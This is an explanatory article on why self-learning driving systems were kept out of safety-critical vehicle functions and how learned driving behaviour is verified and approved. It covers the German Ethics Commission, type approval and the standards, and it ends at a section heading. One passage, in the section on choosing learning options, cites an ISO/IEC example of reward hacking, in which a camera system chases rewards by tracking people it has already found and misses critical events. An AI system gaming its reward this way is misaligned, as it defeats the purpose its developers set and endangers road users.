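# Self-learning driving systems: why they were kept out of safety-critical functions, and how learned driving behaviour is verified

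## Learned and self-learning driving systems, and how vehicles are approved

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving a vehicle, from sensing the road to working the steering and brakes. Developers design almost every ADS for a limited set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). An ODD might be motorways in dry weather, or the streets of one city at any hour. Present-day systems rely heavily on machine learning, so much of their behaviour comes from examples rather than rules written by programmers.

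Developers train and test a *learned system* before releasing it, and its behaviour then stays fixed. Engineers also call such a system frozen. A *self-learning system* keeps changing its own behaviour from experience while in operation. In 2017 a German government ethics commission advised keeping self-learning systems out of functions that can directly endanger people until the systems could be shown to be safe. Vehicle regulators have since tended to favour freezing software before they approve it.

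### The parts of a driving system

Driving software has four jobs. Perception turns the raw signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into objects with positions and speeds. Interpretation assembles those objects into a picture of the scene and predicts how they will move over the next few seconds. Planning picks a manoeuvre and a path. Execution converts the path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. Sources divide these jobs slightly differently. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from an intergovernmental think tank, treats interpretation as part of perception and leaves the choice of destination to the passenger or the service operator.

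When a car approaches a cyclist who is riding towards a parked van, perception detects the cyclist 20 metres ahead, moving at 4 metres per second. Interpretation predicts that the cyclist will probably swerve around the van. Planning chooses a slower path that stays behind the bicycle, and execution applies the brakes. A mistake at any of these steps can lead to the same collision.

In a modular system, developers write a separate piece of software for each job, with a defined output. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical version as a pipeline in which modules pass along boxes drawn around objects and predicted trajectories. This makes faults easier to find. If a car responds badly to a cyclist, for example, an engineer can look at what passed between the modules and see whether the cyclist was missing from the list of detected objects or the planner made poor use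 of a correct list. Engineers can also replace one module without rebuilding the others.

The same outputs also discard information. A box labelled "cyclist" doesn't record a glance over the shoulder, and *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists this loss of scene context among the main weaknesses of modular designs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) identifies a second problem, that developers may tune a perception module to improve a detection score that has little to do with how well the car plans.

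An end-to-end system addresses this by using one trained model to turn sensor data into a path or control commands. Developers train the whole model against the final driving behaviour, so it passes along internally whatever information helped the driving in training. A tester may therefore find no internal list of objects to check. But many systems called end-to-end keep recognisable internal parts, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* points out, and qualify only because developers train those parts together to improve the final driving. For someone verifying a system, the label matters less than whether the model produces intermediate outputs that a person can compare with what was really on the road.

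### Training a neural network

Most learned driving components are artificial neural networks. Stripped of the biological name, a network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training is the search for good weights. In *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* (2022), Wäschle, Thaler and colleagues describe it as an optimisation problem, usually the minimising of a "loss function" that measures how wrong the outputs are. For N training examples, a typical loss is

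L(w) = (1/N) · Σ error( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ )

where xᵢ is an input such as a camera image, yᵢ is the right answer for it, w stands for all the weights, and f(xᵢ; w) is the network's output. The computer works out in which direction a small change to each weight would lower L, makes that change, and repeats:

new w = old w − η · (slope of L at old w)

The step size η is small, and the loop may run millions of times.

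ALVINN, an early experimental lane-keeping system, used a small neural network and was what would now be called an end-to-end system. Its input was a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, or 960 numbers. These fed 4 intermediate nodes, which fed 30 output nodes, each representing a different curvature of the vehicle's path. The network therefore had 960 × 4 + 4 × 30 = 3,960 connections, each with its own weight. Each training example paired an image with the steering angle a human driver had chosen at that moment. Where the network's output differed from the driver's steering, training adjusted the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Modern networks are vastly larger, but they are trained in much the same way.

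Supervised learning uses examples with known answers. In unsupervised learning, the examples have no answers, and the algorithm finds groupings in them, for instance among recorded encounters between vehicles. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives a numerical reward or penalty for them, and training favours the actions that receive higher rewards. Developers can do this in a simulator, where a crash does no harm.

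In all of these methods, the driving behaviour is stored in the network's weights, which depend on the training examples, and not in readable rules such as "brake for pedestrians". The International Transport Forum considers it almost impossible to collect a dataset that covers every situation a vehicle will meet, so the network will eventually face situations that were not in its training data.

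### Offline and online learning

Offline learning takes place outside the vehicle, on collected data, before release or between releases. For example, researchers trained an airbag trigger on records of 40 representative crashes. Each record held 30 values from acceleration, pressure and sound sensors, and was marked "deploy" or "do not deploy". Once installed, a trigger of this kind sorts each new crash into one of these two classes but does not learn from it.

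Online learning happens in the vehicle during operation, so the vehicle's behaviour changes over time. Some automatic gearboxes do this to a limited extent, using adaptive transmission control to adjust gear changes to how the car is driven. Two identical cars can therefore shift differently after some months. Engineers accept this because they let only a few parameters change, and only within narrow limits they can check in advance. A network free to rewrite its own braking behaviour would not have these limits.

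*Fleet learning* lies between these two, and people often mistake it for online learning. A company collects data from many vehicles, retrains the software centrally, tests the result and sends it back as an update. Regulators noticed the difference early. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs, an archive of vehicle-regulation documents, an expert told the UN working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) that regulation still had to address continuous learning in an individual vehicle, as opposed to learning across a fleet.

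A self-learning system can change its weights in use, while a frozen system's weights stay fixed. The International Transport Forum blurs this distinction when it describes the AI code in automated vehicles as "neither stable nor fixed" because it may reconfigure itself in use. Frozen weights do not guarantee the same response to the same image, though. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, note that data at runtime also influence behaviour in some common network designs, for example those with a memory of recent inputs. Such a network may react differently to a half-hidden pedestrian depending on what the cameras recorded a second earlier, because its input includes the recent past, even though it has not learned anything.

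### Learned components on the road in 2026

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, describes its driving model in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The model has two encoders and a decoder. The first encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and other features for fast reactions. The second is a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, which handles rare scenes that need general knowledge. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning ahead and the lane beside it may be physically clear, but the vision-language model can contribute a signal to turn around or take another route. The decoder uses the output of both encoders to predict what other road users will do and to generate possible paths for the car. Learned components therefore do perception, interpretation and much of the planning.

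Waymo first trains large "teacher" models, which are too big to run in a vehicle in real time. It then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce the teachers' behaviour, and these run in the car.

By August 2026, Waymo had passed 200 million miles without a human driver. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo reports that it has moved from many specialised modules to fewer, larger models. It says it rejects a pure end-to-end design, which would turn pixels directly into steering commands, because the failures would be hard to understand. A separate layer in the car checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. This layer also uses AI, not only hand-written rules.

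Waymo also writes that its driver is "constantly getting better". This improvement comes from fleet learning, not from a self-learning system. Software flags poor driving in the fleet's records, developers generate better alternatives as training data, and the retrained model goes through simulation and a safety review before it is used on the road. This is the company's own description and it covers robotaxis, so it is weak evidence about driver assistance in privately owned cars.

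### How much harm an error can do

ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. The amount of proof a function needs depends on the consequences of it going wrong, and one classification from research on vehicle automation sorts functions by those consequences.

| Class | What an error does | Example |
|---|---|---|
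| Not safety-relevant | Endangers nobody | Speech recognition for the music player |
| Safety-relevant | May endanger people, if someone follows bad advice or a warning fails to appear | Blind-spot warning |
| Safety-critical, with supervision | Endangers people directly, unless a supervising human corrects it | Assistant that steers and brakes in a traffic jam |
| Safety-critical, without supervision | Endangers people directly, with nobody in a position to correct it | Driverless taxi |

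Driver assistance that steers and brakes belongs in the third row, because the driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible. Driverless operation belongs in the fourth. On the scale used by the engineering body SAE International, which runs from level 0 to level 5, the dividing line is between level 2, where the driver supervises, and level 3, where the system performs the whole driving task but a person must take over when asked. Level 3 is hard to place because someone is in the driver's seat, but while that person is allowed to look away, nobody is supervising, so the function behaves like one in the bottom row.

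The class depends on the software and the people together. The same network can move from the third row to the fourth if its maker removes the duty to supervise. Supervision is also an unreliable safeguard, because people become worse at overseeing a process as it takes over more of their work. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that drivers can mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving and pay less attention to the road. An assistance system classed in the third row may therefore be rather close to the fourth in practice.

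### Verification, validation and the safety case

Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking that such a system is safe in real use. Wäschle and colleagues give technical definitions of both terms. Both definitions require the tester to supply objective evidence, but they differ in what the evidence must show.

Suppose the software is required to detect a standing adult at 60 metres in daylight. Engineers verify this with tests, which the software passes. The car later approaches someone kneeling to change a tyre, and the software does not detect the person. The software still meets its requirements, but they were too narrow, and validation should have exposed this.

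Test results alone do not show whether a vehicle is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It sets out the claims that support this conclusion and the tests, analyses or records that support each claim. The law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft UN rules for automated driving rest on safety cases and do not set a single pass mark for performance.

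### Type approval and self-certification

In Europe, a public authority decides whether a vehicle may go on sale. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), type approval is the procedure by which an authority certifies that a vehicle type satisfies the relevant rules and technical requirements. The manufacturer then issues a certificate of conformity for each car it builds, stating that the car matches the approved type. Officials do not examine every car. Until the 2018 regulation, they mainly tested prototypes before approval. The regulation also requires member states to make regular spot checks on vehicles already on the market, as the German car industry association VDA explains.

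The United States has no such step. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes federal safety standards, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply. According to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026), the law requires manufacturers to use "reasonable care" when certifying, and the agency does not certify vehicles itself. Enforcement comes after certification. NHTSA has run a compliance testing programme since 1968, and a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify owners and provide a remedy. A European manufacturer must therefore persuade an outsider before it first sells a vehicle with a learned driving function, whereas an American manufacturer must be able to defend its own judgement later.

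In June 2026 a UN vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulations don't cover driver assistance, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries can apply the global technical regulation through either type approval or self-certification, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explainer from the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, while under a parallel instrument, UN Regulation No. 185, participating countries recognise each other's type approvals.

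Either way, the judgement concerns a particular version of a vehicle. A European certificate of conformity ties each car to the type that the authority assessed, and an American manufacturer certifies the vehicle as built. This hardly restricts brakes and tyres, which wear but keep the same design, but software can change. Ullrich and colleagues point out that even fine-tuning, a short round of extra training that adapts an existing network to a task, alters the weights and so makes earlier proofs and validations obsolete. GRVA's position, according to the session report under GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is that a new version of AI software relevant to type approval needs approval too. With fleet learning, an authority has a new version to examine, whereas a car that learned online could produce a new version on every journey.

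## Why a driving system that keeps learning is hard to certify

If a car changes part of its own software on every journey, an approval authority has no fixed system to approve. The German ethics commission advised against self-learning in safety-critical functions in 2017, but explained its reasons in only a few sentences. The full argument needs several premises, some of which also count against frozen networks.

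### The Ethics Commission's report

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving first met on 30 September 2016. Its 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, an auxiliary bishop, the chairman of Germany's federation of consumer organisations, and senior managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Udo di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge, chaired it. He and the transport minister presented the final report on 20 June 2017, according to *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017), a notice from acatech, the German academy of science and engineering. The academy's president had led the working group on responsibility for software.

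*Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (BMVI, 2017) distinguishes learning systems from self-learning ones in section 11.3. Both were already in cars at the time. The Commission gave object identification as an example of a learning system, and the adjustment of a car's handling to its driver as an example of a self-learning one. It observed that each self-learning car would update its own store of knowledge, so the cars would grow more different from one another the longer people drove them.

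Rule 18 allows self-learning in operation if, and to the extent that, it makes driving safer. Under the rule, a self-learning system should be deployed only if it meets the safety requirements for functions that affect vehicle control and does not undermine the Commission's other rules. One of those rules forbids distinguishing between people by age, gender or other personal features in an unavoidable crash. A programmer can obey it by leaving such features out of the code, but a system that learns from experience might start making the distinction without anyone intending it.

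In section 11.3, the Commission therefore advised lawmakers to require a "decoupling" of self-learning from safety-critical functions until it is certain enough that self-learning systems judge situations correctly and meet the safety requirements. In practice, this would mean building the car so that nothing it learns on the road can change how it steers or brakes.

The Commission based the exclusion on the state of the art in 2017, and a developer who could supply the missing certainty would meet the condition for lifting it. In Rule 18, the Commission also recommends sending relevant driving situations to a central catalogue at a neutral body, as a basis for common standards and possibly acceptance tests. The catalogue could provide some of the evidence needed, and a self-learning system could then be given tests that its maker had not chosen.

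The BMVI report also leaves room for learning where an error would do little harm. For example, a car might analyse its owner's driving style and adapt to it as part of human-machine interaction. The Commission's reservation here was about privacy, because a record of how somebody drives can be used for other purposes. The boundary between harmless and safety-critical learning is not entirely clear. Adapting a display to the driver is harmless, but adapting the car's handling could affect how it responds in an emergency. The Commission listed adaptive handling as a self-learning function already in use.

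Section 11.3 also raises the question of who is accountable for a self-learning system, but does not answer it. Decoupling makes the question less urgent. Without decoupling, a car might learn to brake late from its owner's habits, and after a crash the owner and the manufacturer could each blame the other.

### What German law took from the report

The report's advice did not bind manufacturers or authorities. Germany's act on autonomous driving came into force four years later, in July 2021. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, was intended to move driverless vehicles from trials into regular operation.

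Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, place the act in the tradition of the Commission's report. The act gives human life the highest priority when harm is unavoidable and forbids weighing people by personal characteristics. It also requires that a vehicle be able to stop itself in the safest possible place. None of these provisions concerns self-learning. Kriebitz and colleagues regard the act as a cautious proof of concept that lawmakers will later amend.

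The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022) then set detailed approval rules for vehicles that drive themselves in approved areas. Its 18 sections contain no rule on self-learning, but under section 4(5), any change to an autonomous vehicle after approval needs the consent of the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), the federal motor transport authority, before anyone uses it. Under section 6, the KBA must revoke a permit if an unapproved change means that the vehicle no longer meets the permit's conditions, or if the KBA cannot rule out a danger to life or limb.

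Read literally, section 4(5) also covers learned changes, since it does not distinguish between changes a technician installs and changes the car makes itself. A self-learning car would then need official consent after every journey that altered its weights, which would in practice ban such cars. A manufacturer could object that the German verb, *vorgenommen* ("carried out"), refers to changes that somebody makes on purpose, and that the KBA had approved the learning process along with the car. The wording does not settle the matter, but the literal reading probably fits the ordinance better, because the manufacturer's test cases must be able to show that the vehicle is safer than vehicles driven by people, and such a result is weak evidence once the vehicle has changed.

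The ordinance requires the vehicle to perform the driving task while "continuously adapting" (*stetig anpassend*). This refers to its choice of path and speed in traffic, which a frozen system adapts too, so the phrase does not imply self-learning.

German law does allow developers to gather evidence through trials. The KBA can issue testing permits with a wider scope than normal operation, according to a 2026 research paper from the Bundestag, the German parliament. For driverless functions, the ordinance requires a technical supervisor on site to monitor the trial vehicle throughout, and it must be possible to override the system at any time. A developer could presumably study online learning under such a permit, but the application has to describe the changes the developer still intends to make, and the exact result of learning is not known in advance.

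### The premises of the argument

The case against approving a self-learning car for safety-critical functions has five premises:

1. An approval rests on evidence about one version of the software.
2. A car that learns online replaces that version with another.
3. Evidence about the old version need not hold for the new one.
4. Cars that learn separately drift apart, so evidence about one need not hold for the next.
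5. There is no agreed measure of safe driving with which a car could check its own changes.

If all five premises are true, nobody can currently show that a self-learning car is still as safe as the one the authority approved. The first three are enough to put the original approval in doubt, and the other two rule out defending it with evidence pooled from the whole fleet or with the car's own checks on itself.

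The first premise, that approval applies to one version of a system, is hard to dispute and holds for both frozen and self-learning networks. The second is close to a definition of online learning. The other three need more support.

### Why old evidence may not carry over

A network keeps everything it has learned in one set of weights, so a correction for one situation can change what the car does in another. A toy braking system with two inputs shows how. Let x₁ measure how much an object looks like an upright person, and x₂ how much it is moving. The car brakes if

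score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

reaches 1. At approval, w₁ is 1.0 and w₂ is 0.5. A pedestrian who is standing almost still, with x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.1, scores 1.05, and the car brakes. A roadside post, with x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0, scores exactly 1.0, so the car brakes for the post as well.

The driver finds this annoying and presses the accelerator. The car treats that as a correction, meaning that the right score for the post was 0. If the loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.1, the usual training rule gives

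new w₁ = 1.0 − 0.1 × (1.0 − 0) × 1.0 = 0.9

while w₂ stays the same, because x₂ was 0. The post now scores 0.9 and the car drives past it smoothly. But the pedestrian now scores 0.95, and the car no longer brakes.

Real networks have vastly more weights and much better inputs, and many updates would do no damage of this sort. The trouble is that a tester cannot tell which updates are harmless without testing again. (How much road evidence a change wipes out is a separate calculation.)

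A developer who retrains a network centrally can make the same mistake, so this premise also counts against frozen systems whenever a new release is due. But the developer can repeat the pedestrian test before the release and hold the update back if the car fails. A car that learns online may encounter a real pedestrian before anyone has tested its new weights.

### Frozen software on changing roads

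One objection to freezing the software is that driving conditions keep changing. The expected rate of harm, R(w, D), depends on both the software's weights, w, and the mix of roads, weather and road users that the car meets, D. An approval provides evidence about R(w₀, D₀), the rate for the approved weights in the conditions at the time. A few years later, a frozen car is running at R(w₀, D₁) and a self-learning car at R(w₁, D₁), and strictly speaking the original evidence covers neither rate.

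An authority that approves a car today cannot assess how it will handle a future amendment to the traffic code or a large rise in cycling in cities. The car's equipment also ages. The ordinance from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr requires autonomous vehicles to keep meeting their functional requirements despite ageing and wear, and the vehicle's keeper must arrange a full inspection every 90 days. An inspection may well find a worn sensor but is much less likely to find that the software has never learned about a new type of vehicle.

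The objection is correct, and it weakens any claim that a frozen system stays verified indefinitely. But a frozen system is still easier to keep verified than one that keeps learning, because only the conditions change, and every car with that software responds to them in the same way. The developer can therefore use a failure in one city to identify a problem across the whole fleet.

Frozen weights can still be updated during the life of the car. Rule 11 in the BMVI report obliges manufacturers to keep observing the systems they have delivered and to improve them where this is possible and reasonable. Fleet learning can do this, with each change tested before cars use it on the road. However, a known weakness stays in every car until the update arrives.

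### Cars that drift apart

Suppose a manufacturer sells 10,000 identical cars. As long as the weights of the driving system are frozen, every car runs the same system, and each car's record is evidence about all the others. After a year of online learning, the cars run 10,000 different systems, each with a short record of its own. The International Transport Forum cites a rate of one death per 74 million miles of human driving in the United States. A car that covers 10,000 miles a year would need 7,400 years to drive that distance.

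Drift would also complicate crash investigations and recalls. An investigator would have to recover the weights the car was using at the moment of the crash. Finding a fault in them would not show whether other cars had the same fault.

This premise counts only against online learning, and only when cars do not share what they learn. Sharing would keep the cars alike, but it would also spread untested behaviour to the whole fleet.

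When all the cars in a fleet run the same frozen software, an error in it is present in every car at once. The International Transport Forum warns that a software update could lead to a cluster of crashes with a common cause. Cars that had each learned different things might be less exposed to that risk. But a shared fault is probably still easier for an authority to deal with than faults that differ from car to car, since one investigation can find it and one update can remove it.

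### Could a car examine itself?

An authority might accept online learning if the car checked every change before using it, which engineers call runtime verification. The car would monitor its own behaviour, work out a possible change, and apply it only after checking that the changed system stays within safe limits. Production cars may not have the computing power for thorough checks. A more basic difficulty is deciding what the car should check for.

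Crashes are a poor yardstick, because a safe car hardly ever has one. Engineers use substitutes such as time to collision:

TTC = distance to the obstacle ÷ closing speed

A car that is 40 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision (TTC) of 4 seconds. The German ordinance applies the same idea to junctions and crossings, where an autonomous vehicle must keep a calculated time to impact of more than three seconds from anyone with the right of way, unless a different value has a documented justification. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 42 metres in three seconds.

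This test is usable for one kind of manoeuvre, but not for all. When two cars pass in opposite directions on a country road, their predicted paths never cross, so TTC indicates no danger, even though a small swerve by either driver could kill people. Probabilistic methods handle this case better because they predict a range of possible paths for each road user and estimate how likely those paths are to overlap. But they depend on simplified assumptions about weather, sensor errors and human behaviour, and they still need a way to weigh a likely minor collision against an unlikely fatal one.

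No accepted measure combines all of this into a judgement of whether a car drives safely. The International Transport Forum wrote in 2025 that the question of how safe is safe enough was still unsettled, even for authorities assessing a vehicle from outside.

Developers of frozen systems must also decide what counts as safe, but they can use recorded data, consult outside experts and take months to do it. A car that checks itself has only its own sensors and software. If an update makes it worse at detecting cyclists, the time-to-collision calculation will leave out the cyclists it misses, and the update may pass the check. A separate monitor that does not learn could catch some of these errors, but an authority would have to approve the monitor as well.

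### The comparison with human drivers

People pass one driving test and then keep learning for decades, usually without being retested. Their crash risk falls with age until somewhere between 40 and 50, partly because of experience. According to the International Transport Forum, a licence shows that someone is fit to drive, knows the rules and handled a car well enough on the day of the test, but it does not guarantee safe driving. Examiners pass beginners expecting them to improve, so it seems fair to ask why a car should not be approved on the same basis.

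The expectation of improvement is much better founded for people, because examiners can rely on long experience of how new drivers turn out, and there is no such record for self-learning cars. The International Transport Forum points out that AI models do not turn experience into safe behaviour as people do, so it is risky to certify a system once and assume that it will get better. A person who skids on a wet bend will probably slow down on other wet bends. A network changes its weights to reduce a numerical error, and what it learns may be too narrow or, as in the example of the roadside post, dangerous.

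Human drivers' learning is also partly supervised. Police check speeds, other road users report erratic driving, and drivers are accountable for what they do. These checks mostly come after the bad driving. If self-learning cars were supervised the same way, untested changes would go on the road first and other people would discover the faults. Society tolerates this with human drivers partly because nobody can inspect a person's driving habits before each trip, but a developer can test a new version of software before anyone is exposed to it.

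The comparison can also support more testing. The International Transport Forum suggests regular recertification for automated vehicles, and a kind of learner's permit that would keep a human supervisor on board until there is enough confidence in the system. Such a permit might suit a self-learning car during trials, but it would not help much if the car kept learning after the supervisor left.

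The objection does show that retesting after every change is not a universal principle of road safety. Requiring it of cars is still reasonable as long as nobody can predict how learning will change their behaviour.

### Does approved software rewrite itself?

In 2025 the International Transport Forum wrote, under the heading "What and when to certify?", that AI code is liable to reconfigure itself in use. The Forum argues that if this happens, the original certificate no longer applies, because that certificate covered a different combination of vehicle and software.

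Changing one part of a vehicle can also affect the certification of parts that have not changed. If an authority certified automatic brakes together with a particular hazard detector and the detector later changes, the authority has not examined the new combination, even though the brakes are the same. A new lidar unit would create another untested combination. The Forum concludes that authorities need a broader approach than certifying one model at a time, one that also covers the supporting infrastructure and the companies responsible for the vehicle.

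This is sound as a warning about what could happen, but poorly supported as a description of cars already on the road. The passage gives no example of a vehicle that rewrites its driving code after certification, and the source it cites is the Forum's own 2018 report. Elsewhere, the 2025 report quotes a definition of AI from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, under which systems differ in how much they adapt after deployment. Under that definition, only some AI systems rewrite themselves.

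The way networks work is another reason to doubt that a car learns just by being driven. Running a network and training it are separate operations. To learn on the road, a car would need a source of correct answers, the training program and a way to overwrite its weights, all of which a developer would have to build in deliberately.

Waymo relies on fleet learning, but its account does not cover other manufacturers, so it cannot rule out that some cars on the road change their own driving software. The adaptive gearbox shows that narrow forms of online learning exist. Public evidence does not establish that present fleets use driving systems that rewrite their own software, but authorities should be ready for them.

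The point about combinations applies in both cases, because a central update can disrupt them too. Elsewhere in the report, the International Transport Forum suggests that vehicles might need recertification when their hardware or software changes beyond a certain threshold. This approach suits separate releases, which an authority can examine one at a time.

Continuous learning could produce a total change above such a threshold even if each step stayed below it. If a car's stopping distance grew by 10 centimetres a week, no weekly change would look alarming, but after a year the car would need an extra 5.2 metres to stop. The authority would have to compare each car with the approved version rather than with the same car a week earlier.

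### What a freeze gives up

Keeping online learning out of safety-critical functions may also result in avoidable deaths. Under the Commission's rule 2, authorities may license automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving. Under rule 6, introducing such systems may be an ethical duty if they can prevent harm. By the same reasoning, refusing to use a kind of learning that would prevent crashes needs a justification.

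If a car brakes slightly too late at a blind junction on its owner's way to work, online learning might correct this by the next morning. Without online learning, the car would repeat the mistake until the next release, or longer if the developer didn't notice it.

It is uncertain how much safety is lost by freezing a system, but fleet learning may recover a good part of it. Dangerous events are rare, so a single car has few to learn from, while a developer can collect data on them from thousands of cars. Reinforcement learning also has to try unfamiliar actions, which can injure someone on a public road but not in a simulator.

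Fleet learning cannot easily match the speed of a system that keeps learning in the car, or its close fit to one driver, one car or one stretch of road. That fit may be worth having for comfort settings, where an error does little harm. For steering and braking, a developer would have to show that faster learning prevents more crashes than unchecked changes cause.

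## Deciding which functions may learn, and when learning must stop

For each function in a car, the development team has to decide early on whether the function may change after release, and how. The decision determines how much evidence the team will need and how often it will have to gather that evidence again. There are four options:

1. No learning after release. The function keeps its released software for the life of the car.
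2. Adaptation within fixed limits. The car adjusts a few values itself, inside a range that the developer checked in advance.
3. Fleet learning, with tested updates.
4. Online learning in the vehicle, without fixed limits.

One car can use all four. Its airbag trigger might never change, its gearbox might adapt within limits, its perception system might improve through updates, and its voice control might learn on board to recognise the owner's accent.

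A function that never changes is the easiest to verify, because the developer has only one version to test. A fixed function works well for an airbag trigger, since the physics of a crash doesn't change, but poorly for perception, since new kinds of scooter and delivery robot keep appearing on the road.

Fleet learning can teach the network about the new scooter, but the team has to show that the car is still safe every time it releases an update, which could be four times a year.

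Online learning would be faster, but it is difficult to certify, and a single car may never encounter some dangerous situations. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC discuss this second problem in TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces unchanged. They warn that a model which keeps reinforcing what it observes can overemphasise common situations and overlook rare, critical ones. A commuter's car might pass 100,000 vehicles in a year and never meet a child running out from behind a bus. If the car trains itself on that year's driving, it may get worse at responding to such a child, even though every journey went well.

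A self-learning system can also earn high rewards without doing its intended task, which engineers call reward hacking. In ISO and IEC's example, a camera system earns rewards for detecting people, so it keeps following the people it has found and may miss critical events elsewhere. A developer who trains offline has a chance to notice this before release.

### Adaptation within fixed limits

Suppose an automatic gearbox may move the engine speed at which it changes up by at most 300 revolutions per minute in either direction. After each journey it calculates an adjustment and applies this rule:

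new value = min( upper limit, max( lower limit, old value + adjustment ) )

The value stays within the range however oddly somebody drives. The developer therefore only has to show that the car is safe at every value the gearbox could reach, without predicting which one it will learn. This is the same kind of task as verifying a number of frozen systems.

The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of adjustable values. Three adjustable values with ten settings each give 1,000 combinations, which a developer can test in simulation. ALVINN, the early lane-keeping network, had 3,960 weights. If each could take just two values, there would be 2³⁹⁶⁰ combinations, a number with 1,193 digits. Limiting each weight to a narrow range would not help much, because many tiny changes can add up to a large change in steering.

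Bounded adaptation therefore works best for a few values with a clear physical meaning. The limits have to be set in software that the learning process cannot alter. The developer also has to test how the adapted values interact with other functions, and a workshop should be able to restore the original settings.

How narrow the limits must be depends on the function, and a range that would be harmless in a gearbox can be far too wide for a camera. ISO and IEC describe models that estimate correction factors from their own inputs, for cases where the input data have shifted and retraining is not feasible. A car might use this method to correct for a camera that has moved slightly in its mount. If the estimate of the camera's direction is wrong by 1 degree, an object 60 metres away appears about 1 metre to the side of its true position, and a car parked on the hard shoulder may seem to be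 partly in the lane. An error of 0.1 degrees shifts the object by only about 10 centimetres.

However, the car cannot learn anything really new this way. Correcting the camera angle, for example, doesn't help a network recognise electric scooters if it was never trained on them.

### Comfort settings, perception and path planning

The four options have different merits for different functions.

| Option | Comfort settings | Perception | Path planning |
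|---|---|---|---|
| No learning after release | Safe, but ignores the driver's habits | Easiest to verify, but falls behind as new road users appear | Easiest to verify, but falls behind as traffic rules change |
| Adaptation within fixed limits | A good fit for most settings | Suitable for small sensor corrections | Suitable for a few preferences, such as a larger following distance |
| Fleet learning | Useful for new features | The best general choice | The best general choice |
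| Online learning | Acceptable if the setting cannot affect driving | Should stay out on present evidence | Should stay out on present evidence |

Perception is particularly poorly suited to online learning, because a car that fails to detect a cyclist usually has no way to identify the mistake. A developer can find it by having people label the recording or by comparing the recording with data from better sensors. Planning gives the car a little more feedback, since it can register hard braking, but a near miss doesn't show which other path would have been safer.

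Some comfort settings affect safety indirectly, which makes it harder to decide whether a car may learn them. A cruise control might learn how closely its owner likes to follow other cars and, over some months, shorten the gap from 2 seconds to 1.2. At 108 km/h, the car would then follow at 36 metres instead of 60. Its automatic emergency brake is a separate function with frozen software, but it would have to activate more often and with less room.

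The team could solve this by setting a minimum gap and testing the emergency brake at that gap, which turns online learning into bounded adaptation. A learned cabin temperature setting needs no such precaution. For any setting that learns, the team should check whether it can increase the demands on a safety function, even if it doesn't control the brakes.

### How older standards kept machine learning out

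Older safety standards left little room for machine learning of any kind, including networks that never change after release. More recent guidance allows such networks under certain conditions but still advises caution about online learning.

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262 is its adaptation for road vehicles. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. Its third part, IEC 61508-3, rates the suitability of software techniques for each level. A blog post by the chipmaker Analog Devices, *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a common reading of these ratings, in which AI is neutral at SIL 1 and not recommended at higher levels.

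That reading is probably too broad. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469, the entry's full title is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and it appears in a table of techniques for software architecture. It appears to concern AI that corrects faults in a system, not a network that detects pedestrians. "Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban, since a developer may still use the technique after justifying it to the assessor.

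But the developer of a pedestrian detector found no entry in favour of machine learning either. In TR 5469, ISO and IEC acknowledge that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. They also note that the fault-correction entry is under review for future editions.

ISO 26262 was a poor fit for trained software because it expects engineers to write down what the software must do and trace each requirement through the design and the code to a test. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) still lists this traceability among the main duties of vehicle software developers.

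The first difficulty with a neural network is writing a clear requirement. ISO and IEC give the example of "detect all pedestrians", which leaves unclear whether a person in a wheelchair is included. The second difficulty is that no line of code deals with wheelchairs. ISO and IEC conclude that rules for writing code can apply to the software libraries that run a network, but are very difficult to apply to the trained model.

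ISO 26262 also concentrates on malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. But a network can miss the wheelchair user while every component works as designed. A newer standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards, which come from the limits of a function's performance.

### The route that newer guidance opened

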